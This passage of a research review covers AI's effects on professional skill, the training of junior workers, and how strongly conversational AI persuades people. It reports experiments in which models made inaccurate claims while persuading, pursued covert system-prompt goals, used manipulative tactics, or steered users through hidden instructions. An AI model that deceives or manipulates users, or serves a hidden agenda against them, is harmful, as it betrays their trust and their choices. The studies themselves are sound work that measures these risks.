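| Doctors (colonoscopy) | Budzyń and colleagues | Share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma | Worse | Other changes that winter may explain the fall, and later studies did not reproduce it |
| Airline pilots | Casner and colleagues | Errors in a flight simulator | Hand flying mostly sound, navigation poor | No earlier scores or comparison group |
| Accountants | Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | Staff accounts of what happened after the firm replaced its software | Worse | One firm, and no test of skill |
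| Customer support agents | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Length of chats during outages | Better | Measures speed and not quality, and outages were rare |
| Programmers | Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a new programming library | Worse | Tests new learning in one session, not established skill |
| Lawyers | Bednar and colleagues | Quality of a legal memo | Better | Students in one session, some with AI-assisted notes |
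| Freelancers | Rajpal | None | Predicted to be worse | An argument, with no measure of skill |

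## How professions train their next experts when AI does the junior work

Even if today's experts keep their skills, a profession needs beginners who can eventually replace them. Most professions train beginners on the job. A first-year lawyer checks contracts, a junior analyst builds spreadsheets, and both learn from the experienced people who correct their work. The money the firm earns from this routine work helps pay for the training. If AI can do the work more cheaply, the firm has less reason to hire beginners.

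### How juniors pay for their training

The economist Gary Becker asked why a firm would teach general skills, which are just as useful to its rivals. He answered that workers pay for the training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. In *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. That revenue covers the associate's salary and helps pay for the training.

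Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, modeled this bargain mathematically. The novice has no savings and can't borrow, because a lender can't repossess knowledge. The novice can also leave with the knowledge at any time. So the expert teaches bit by bit, and in exchange keeps everything the novice produces until training ends.

The formulas are simplest if time is continuous. Let *y* be what a fully trained person produces in a year, *r* the interest rate and *T* the length of training in years. A novice who produces *x* a year and leaves now has future earnings worth *x*/*r*. Staying for another *s* years and then earning *y* is worth (*y*/*r*) × *e*^(−*rs*), where *e* is about 2.718. The expert teaches just enough to make the two equal, so the novice's output grows at the rate *r* until training ends. In today's money, the expert receives

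*T* × *y* × *e*^(−*rT*).

Longer training means more years of payment, but each year's payment is worth less. The expert does best when *T* = 1/*r*, and the novice then starts at *y*/*e*, or about 37% of full output. The expert provides this initial knowledge for free because the novice has nothing to pay with yet.

### When training stops paying

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI to the model. AI makes the novice's simplest work worthless, so the novice is useful only above a floor, *a*, the output of someone who knows just enough to do better than AI. But AI may also raise the ceiling, *y*, because an expert can do more with it. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that the question is whether the floor or the ceiling grows faster.

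The result depends on the ratio *y*/*a*. If it is above *e*, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. The earlier model helps explain why. The expert wants the novice to start at *y*/*e*, and a floor below that level changes nothing. If the floor is higher, the expert has to give away more knowledge at the start and has less left to sell. Treating the floor like the starting output of a novice who can already produce something, training lasts ln(*y*/*a*)/*r* years and is worth

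*a* × ln(*y*/*a*)/*r*

to the expert. Training stops when this is less than it costs the expert to provide.

The table applies these formulas to a law firm, using invented numbers and an interest rate of 20%. Dollar amounts are in thousands.

| Situation | Floor *a* | Trained output *y* | Ratio | Years of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 300 | none | 5.0 | 552 |
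| AI does the simplest work | 100 | 300 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 552 |
| AI does most junior work | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 405 |
| AI nearly matches a trained lawyer | 270 | 300 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 142 |
| The same AI triples a trained lawyer's output | 270 | 900 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1,655 |

If supervising an associate costs the firm 200, it stops training only in the fourth case. The firm can therefore keep training when the ratio is below *e*, though training is no longer guaranteed to be as profitable as before. For example, with a floor of 200 and a trained output of 400, the ratio is 2, but training is worth 693, more than without AI.

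Shorter training is also partly good news. Garicano and Rayo's earlier paper shows that experts deliberately teach slowly, because a novice who learned everything at once would leave without paying for the training. In the third case, the associate is fully trained in two years instead of five.

The model treats training as something the expert sells and leaves out other reasons to train, such as a partner's need for a successor. It therefore probably describes large firms with many juniors better than a small practice whose owner wants to retire.

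### Why firms may train too few people

A firm that pays to train someone may lose them to a rival. Suppose training a junior costs $200,000, and the junior's routine work brings in $100,000 during that time. Once trained, the worker is worth $300,000 to whichever firm employs them and has a 60% chance of staying. The firm expects to gain $180,000 for a net cost of $100,000, so it trains the junior. If AI takes over the routine work, the net cost rises to $200,000, which is more than the firm expects to gain. It stops training juniors, even though each one trained would still have produced $300,000 of value for firms as a group.

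*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares a profession's experts to a shared pasture. A firm that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings, but the loss is shared by every firm that might have hired the expert that junior would have become. Unlike overgrazing, which soon shows, a shortage of experts may stay hidden for years because the existing ones are still at work. Lovett expects less trouble in nursing and the building trades, where beginners learn through physical work that AI can't do.

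Lovett calls the shortage a prediction, not an observed outcome. But he treats it as established that people who perform well with AI may be less capable without it, citing the Polish colonoscopy study among others. The evidence in earlier sections is more mixed, since several studies found no loss of unaided performance. The free-riding argument doesn't depend on this point, only on firms training fewer people and beginners being unable to learn the work as well elsewhere.

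Medicine partly avoids the problem because American taxpayers help pay for doctors' hospital training through Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes that firms that automate junior jobs should pay into a common fund for similar training in other professions.

### Worse mentors and later pay

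Beginners could learn less even if they all still found jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices as acquiring the tacit knowledge of the expert they work with, which includes skills that can't be fully written down, such as how to handle a difficult client. In the model, when AI takes over some junior tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The displaced novices work with weaker experts, learn less, and later become weaker mentors themselves.

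In the model, output grows each period by a factor of *n*^θ, where *n* is the number of novices each expert trains and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's numerical example, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts *n* from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately jumps by 68%, because machines are more productive than novices and more experts can now find novices to work for them. But growth per period drops from 30% to 10%, and after three periods output is lower than it would have been without the new automation. If a period is ten years, which fits the example's discount rate, the gain lasts about thirty years.

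That prediction depends on the strong assumptions that novices copy their mentor's skill exactly, cannot borrow to pay for a better mentor, and cannot accept a wage below zero, and that each expert can run only one project at a time. If AI frees enough of the best experts' time to run several projects, they may take on more novices and growth may speed up. Ide acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go. He cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code, which supports the idea that mentors matter.

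Ide's result relies on a market failure, because novices cannot pay for the mentors they want. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can reduce output even when everyone can borrow freely and no market fails. In its model, cheap automation lowers junior wages and raises senior wages. With one plausible set of values, a career that paid 40 in the junior years and 60 in the senior years might instead pay 36 and 64.4. Total pay rises slightly, but if someone starting out values senior pay only two-thirds as much as junior pay, the value of the career falls from 80 to 78.9. Some people then choose other work, and the profession ends up with fewer experts.

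Automating junior work lowers output when the automation is only just good enough to be worth adopting. Once it is much better, the gains outweigh the loss of experts. Asriyan and colleagues also show that any policy to prevent the fall in output would hurt someone, such as the current seniors whose pay has gone up.

A test using US Census data about robots and software is consistent with one of the model's predictions. Employment fell more in industries where automation was concentrated in junior tasks than in those where it was concentrated in senior ones. But the data concern older technology, and a fall in employment doesn't show that an industry ran short of skilled people.

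### Knowledge that everyone draws on

Professions also depend on knowledge that many people build up together. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) divides the knowledge a person needs for a good decision into general and specific. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge of how bonds work and specific knowledge of how much risk they can bear. People usually learn both at once, and some of what they learn adds to the general knowledge that others can use. They ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to study.

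AI that gives good personal recommendations removes much of the reason to study. Each person makes better decisions at first, but the community adds less to its general knowledge. In a simplified example, the quality of a decision is general knowledge multiplied by specific knowledge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If general knowledge is 0.8 and specific knowledge is 0.5, quality is 0.40. If AI raises specific knowledge to 0.9, quality rises to 0.72. If people then stop studying and general knowledge falls to 0.4, quality drops to 0.36, lower than before AI.

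In the full model, general knowledge can eventually fall to zero if AI is accurate enough and people cut back sharply on learning when it helps them. Beyond some point, more accurate AI can leave people worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the precision of AI recommendations, and a summary by MIT's Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Such a cap would give people worse advice now to avoid a loss that nobody has yet observed, so the case for it depends heavily on the model being right. In the model, better ways of sharing what people learn would help without making AI's advice worse.

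Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make a single choice about how much to learn, with no older generation alongside them to pass knowledge on. The objection matters most for the prediction of total collapse, because real communities include people who study a subject for enjoyment and would keep some general knowledge alive. But overlapping generations don't remove the danger entirely, since Ide's model includes them and still predicts slower growth.

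The model also assumes that AI can't fully replace human learning as a source of general knowledge. In a version where AI generates some new knowledge, the stock of general knowledge falls but never reaches zero.

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there and concludes that collapse is possible but not guaranteed. The loss of knowledge may be smaller than the decline in posts, because many of the questions people no longer post may already have answers on the site.

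### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

The most cited evidence on hiring is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In US payroll records, they found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming. Experienced workers in the same jobs saw no similar fall.

The 16% fall is relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 16% of young workers lost their jobs. For example, if employment of young people rose by 10% in less exposed jobs and fell by 7.6% in exposed ones, the relative fall would be 16%.

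Another US study, by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment held steady. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, reports that the reduction came mainly from slower hiring and that promotions of existing juniors rose.

Other results conflict with these. Ide lists a US study that found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers, and a Brazilian study that found AI displaced young office workers but helped young production workers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had spread widely with little measurable effect on earnings.

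The main rival explanation is rising interest rates. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Programming is both highly exposed to AI and common in companies that depend on cheap borrowing, so the two causes are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen adjusted for shocks that affected a whole employer, so a company that cut all its jobs equally would not produce their result. But companies under pressure often freeze hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a freeze hits young people hardest, with or without AI.

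By late 2026, it was still unclear whether AI was reducing job opportunities for juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a November paper, cites an October article by Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker in the journal of a German employment research institute. The article's title gives a qualified all-clear on whether AI is a job killer for beginners. McKinsey Quarterly reported that in a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent managers, almost three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to decrease hiring. A third of employers also said that AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. Young people could therefore keep getting jobs but miss this practice, and employment figures would not show it.

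In the United States, hiring of young people has probably weakened in some jobs exposed to AI. It is much less certain how much of the decline AI caused, and none of these studies measured whether a profession is producing fewer experts.

### Removing a job's easy tasks or its hard ones

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe every job as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of expertise. A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays, consults with patients and manages staff. Automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. Suppose a job has three tasks that require skill levels of 2, 4 and 9, for an average of 5. The average rises to 6.5 if AI takes over the easiest task and falls to 3 if it takes over the hardest.

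When automation removes the easy tasks from a job, fewer people can do what remains, so pay tends to rise while employment falls. Removing the hard tasks lets more people do the job, and pay tends to fall. Autor and Thompson contrasted accounting clerks with inventory clerks using several decades of US data. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping to computers but kept the problem-solving, and they became fewer and better paid. Inventory clerks lost much of the work that had required expertise, and they became more numerous and worse paid.

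Removing the hard tasks from a job is deskilling in Braverman's older sense. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) similarly finds that when workers can take difficult questions to AI instead of a senior colleague, a firm does best by requiring its frontline staff to know less, so it can pay them less.

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic used data on how people use Claude to estimate whether AI would take over more of the skilled or the less skilled work in people's jobs. The tasks people brought to Claude required an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for tasks across the economy. If those tasks disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would on average require less education. Travel agents, for example, would no longer plan complicated trips but would still handle ticketing and payments. Some jobs would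 change in the opposite way, such as that of property managers, who would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations.

The estimate makes three doubtful assumptions: that AI completely takes over every task it is used for, that the rest of the job stays the same, and that years of education measure skill well. A travel agent who plans trips with Claude may still have to judge the plans, and may spend the time saved on harder cases. The estimate describes what would happen if these assumptions held and is not evidence that jobs have already become less skilled.

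AI can make it harder to become an expert whether it removes a job's easy tasks or its hard ones. If it removes the easy tasks, the job demands more skill, but beginners lose the work that used to build that skill. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes this argument in reply to Autor and warns that losing early practice could later weaken senior judgement. If AI removes the hard tasks, beginners can enter more easily but have less chance to learn difficult work.

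### Faster learning, and skills that nobody needs

AI might also train beginners faster than routine work did. The new customer support agents described earlier became proficient much sooner with AI and seemed to keep some of the gain without it. Garicano also cites trials with 4,867 software developers, in which those who used an AI coding tool completed about 26% more tasks and the less experienced gained most. But those developers still had the tool, so the trials do not show that they learned anything.

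In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano explained how such gains can coexist with the fall in junior hiring. AI makes juniors more productive while it still needs human supervision, but once it can do the job alone, the firm no longer needs them. A tool that helps juniors learn faster now could therefore eliminate their jobs a few years later.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that people replace lost practice with simulated practice, using AI to try out many decisions where mistakes do little harm. A junior lawyer could negotiate a hundred simulated contracts in the time a real one takes. This should work best where the simulation gives reliable feedback on decisions. It would do less for tacit knowledge, which is hard to build into a simulation because nobody has written it down.

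Firms could also redesign junior jobs. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a call-centre career in which a beginner starts by answering calls, then handles the cases AI can't resolve, checks AI's work, designs its conversations and finally supervises operations. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such careers or hire fewer juniors. The incentives in Garicano and Rayo's model suggest that firms will pay only if the junior's checking is worth something to them from early on.

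Finally, some expertise may stop being worth passing on. If AI can review contracts reliably without supervision, the next generation of lawyers won't need to learn how, and their time is better spent on something else. Lovett explicitly assumes that AI will keep needing expert oversight. An expert can take ten years or more to train, so firms that stop hiring beginners now are in effect betting that AI will no longer need those experts in the late 2030s. If they are wrong, they won't be able to train the missing experts quickly.

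## How much a conversation with AI changes beliefs and actions

If professions train fewer experts, more people will depend on advice from AI, so it matters how easily an AI can change their minds. Researchers usually measure this by instructing an AI to argue for a position and seeing how far people move towards it. These studies measure persuasion, which is not necessarily manipulation. Most of the evidence so far is about political opinions.

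### Nine minutes of political argument

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

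On average, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. Those who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points, so someone who began at 35 would typically end at about 50, the middle of the scale. Talking with GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for reading a 200-word text it wrote. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so people had not simply told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

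Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Extra movement in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power (estimate) | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
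| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Personalisation mattered least, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each listener. The models received each person's first rating and their reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, party and other details. A chatbot may have much more information about someone who uses it every day, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect on such users.

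The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which draft reply would change a person's mind most. With these predictions, a small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need a leading company's cooperation.

Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models were less persuasive when they tried to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values than when they were simply told to persuade. The same was true when they tried to copy deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen at length and draw out people's own experiences. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

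But the models became less accurate as they made more claims. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The researchers estimate that an AI with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation. About seven of those claims (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation in the average condition.

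The inaccurate claims may be a side effect rather than what persuades people. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped run the experiments, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model pressed for more facts may run out of reliable ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it did not become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if false claims persuade no better than true ones, people still end up believing some of them.

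### From opinions to signatures

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether AI can also get people to act. They ran two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

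Compared with a chat about something neutral, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. The second experiment also used new instructions and some new petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive. In the 2025 experiment, people also gave the organisation an average of eight pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4.

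The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations compare groups of people, not individuals, and are imprecise because there are so few groups. With 15 groups, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55.

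The results for factual argument are more convincing. In the 2026 experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

Part of the explanation is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who dislikes the petition on pig farming may become neutral and still not sign, while a longtime supporter of the cause may sign because the AI asked, with no change in opinion.

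Earlier studies that measured only opinions can show that AI changes what people say they think, but not which technique would get them to act. They also miss supporters who act without changing their minds. The Science study's ranking of techniques, which puts facts near the top, is therefore a ranking of how well they change opinions.

Those results still matter when people are going to act anyway. People can ignore a petition, but someone who has decided to vote has to choose a candidate, and a changed opinion can change that choice. Petition signing may therefore understate how much opinions matter for other decisions.

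### AI against human persuaders

People have always tried to persuade each other, so AI matters most if it does so better or more cheaply than people do. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (other papers cite an earlier version under Philipp Schoenegger's name). Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers could win money for accuracy, and human persuaders could win money for being persuasive.

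Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human persuader argued for 59.9% of the time. People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. That rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, by about eight points in either direction.

The AI's lead shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points on the first to roughly four on the tenth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they noticed the AI was unreliable. This is only partly reassuring, because half the advice was bad and the quiz covered trivia and other questions that people knew something about. People would have far less reason to suspect an adviser that is wrong only occasionally.

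Most of those human persuaders were amateurs. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited stronger persuaders, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

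| Human persuaders | Movement in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

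AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiments also used only typed chat, which suits a language model better than people who are used to persuading others aloud.

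Claude Opus 4.6 was also better than human canvassers at getting people to donate money. Participants could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by 21 pence. Studies of opinions are a poor guide to which technique gets people to act, but their finding that AI is more persuasive than humans did hold for this action.

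The effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Why people argue back less

AI may also persuade people because they resist it less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

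Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI cannot be persuaded. Many participants saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed. Arguing back is one way people test a claim. For example, someone who objects that they sleep badly after evening exercise has to recall their own experience and compare it with what the AI said. People can skip this step if they don't argue. The topics were minor, though, and people may argue harder about their health or money.

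Other studies find that people trust AI less than human advisers. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study in which people trusted identical cybersecurity advice less when they believed it came from AI. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy but followed moral advice from AI as readily as advice from humans. Both results could hold if people also resist AI advice less, which would partly offset their lower trust. Surveys of trust in AI would then be a poor measure of how much it influences people.

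Arguing back may not help. MIT Sloan describes a study in which BCG consultants questioned a language model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its original answer more strongly the harder they challenged it. This is useful when the answer is correct, but users who can't tell whether it is may take the model's persistence as a sign that it is.

### Who would listen without being paid?

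Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI persuades people in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much elsewhere. He argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay participants to talk to the AI, while a campaign has to compete with everything else people could be doing.

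Ben Tappin, who worked on both the Science study and the petition experiments, argued in a December 2025 preprint that exposure matters more than persuasiveness. Online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer. For example, a conversation that moves people 10 points but reaches one person in a thousand would shift average opinion by 0.01 points. An advertisement that moves people 0.1 points but reaches half the population would shift it by 0.05 points.

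Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than one would expect from the low price of running a chatbot.

The sceptics' case has limits. Participants in the Science study could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so many were willing to keep talking. However, the actions people took in the experiments were easy to take, since a signature takes a minute and the donations came from money the researchers had just provided. The results therefore don't show whether AI could as easily persuade someone to get vaccinated or change their diet.

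Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the argument about attention directly in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for their own purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

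The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, and that 1-point change could be due to chance. The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points in the same vote.

Lack of exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. The chatbot raised the policy in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to bring it up. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18, five times the actual figure.

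The rest of the gap is probably because the chatbot's remarks about the policy were short and many people had heard them weeks before the final survey. The remarks had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of hearing it was 0.14, about two-fifths as large as that of the open conversation. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

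Few conversations with AI are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from September 2026, less than two months before the US midterm elections, in which about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. In about one in 10,000, the user asked whom or what to vote for.

### When people ask for the advice

The argument about attention is much weaker for professional advice. The woman with chest pain opened the chat herself, described her symptoms and read the answer closely because she wanted to know what to do. Nobody had to pay for her attention, and the AI could mention a drug without a pretext.

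She was also likely to take something for her pain whatever the AI said, much as a committed voter is going to vote, so the AI only had to affect which drug she chose. A petition campaign, by contrast, has to persuade people to do something they could easily ignore. The weak results for passing remarks about basic income are therefore a poor guide to what happens when the AI's recommendation is the answer to the user's question.

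In a British trial of 2,302 people, 75% of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later said they had followed its advice, though it did not improve their well-being (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and the figure was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

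These figures don't show how much the AI changed people's decisions. Someone who already planned to see a doctor could truthfully say they had followed the AI's advice to see one. People may also misremember, or say what they think the researchers want to hear. To measure the AI's influence, researchers would have to randomly vary what it recommends and record what people then do. The researchers also arranged and paid for these conversations, so participants may have cared less about the answers than people who seek advice on their own.

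AI can also make its advice easier to follow. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 and human persuaders discussed personal choices with people. GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as the humans and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands to buy or universities to attend. Specific recommendations like these save people the work of comparing options, but also leave the choice of brand to the AI.

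According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues found that people were much less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. This protects people only from mistakes they can recognise in the reasoning. A patient who has never studied medicine would notice if the AI gave no reason for choosing a drug, but probably wouldn't notice if the reason was plausible but false. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that someone had lied to them or made things up (correlation 0.05). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it.

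## Advisers with hidden aims: covert instructions, advertising and flattery

When the woman with chest pain asks an AI which drug to take, the answer may not be the best one for her, for three reasons. A company that builds a health app on a language model can instruct the model to favour the company's own products. The firm that runs the model may earn money from advertisers who want her to buy something. The model may have learned in training to tell people what they like to hear, without anyone intending it.

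### Instructions the user cannot see

A business that offers a chatbot usually writes a *system prompt*, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. Most system prompts contain harmless instructions, such as what tone to use, but they can also contain a goal the user doesn't know about.

Akbulut and colleagues tested the effect of such goals with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but was instructed not to deceive them. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. The rest read cards that argued for one side.

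An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model had the covert goal but was not told to manipulate.

The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the people who started on the opposing side switched to the favoured one. It also shows how many people gave up or risked part of their bonus.

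| Domain and outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy conversations, the share of replies with manipulative tactics more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the difference in how many people switched sides (49% against 46%) could be due to chance. People changed their minds more often in conversations where the model maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information, but less often in those with appeals to fear or guilt, which may backfire. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already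 resisting.

The model had the most influence in finance. However, people invested their bonus in whatever split they had settled on, so the higher investment rate may be partly because talking to the model made them more confident in their choice. People who talked to a model that had only a covert goal also trusted its motives, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision.

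The health results were much weaker. The model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards at getting people to switch. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured supplement, it strengthened the preference of 50%, compared with 58% for the cards. The model instructed to manipulate got more people to switch than the cards did, but neither version led significantly more people to pay for a trial.

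This doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards were also more persuasive than those in the other domains, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. A more capable health adviser might have more influence.

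The study also had no group that talked to a chatbot without a hidden goal. Part of the difference between the chatbots and the cards may therefore come from conversation itself, since people who can ask questions about a fund may understand it better and feel more ready to choose it. Indian participants were more likely than those from other countries to commit money in the health and policy tasks, although fewer of them became more convinced of what they already believed.

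### A comparison with a neutral chatbot

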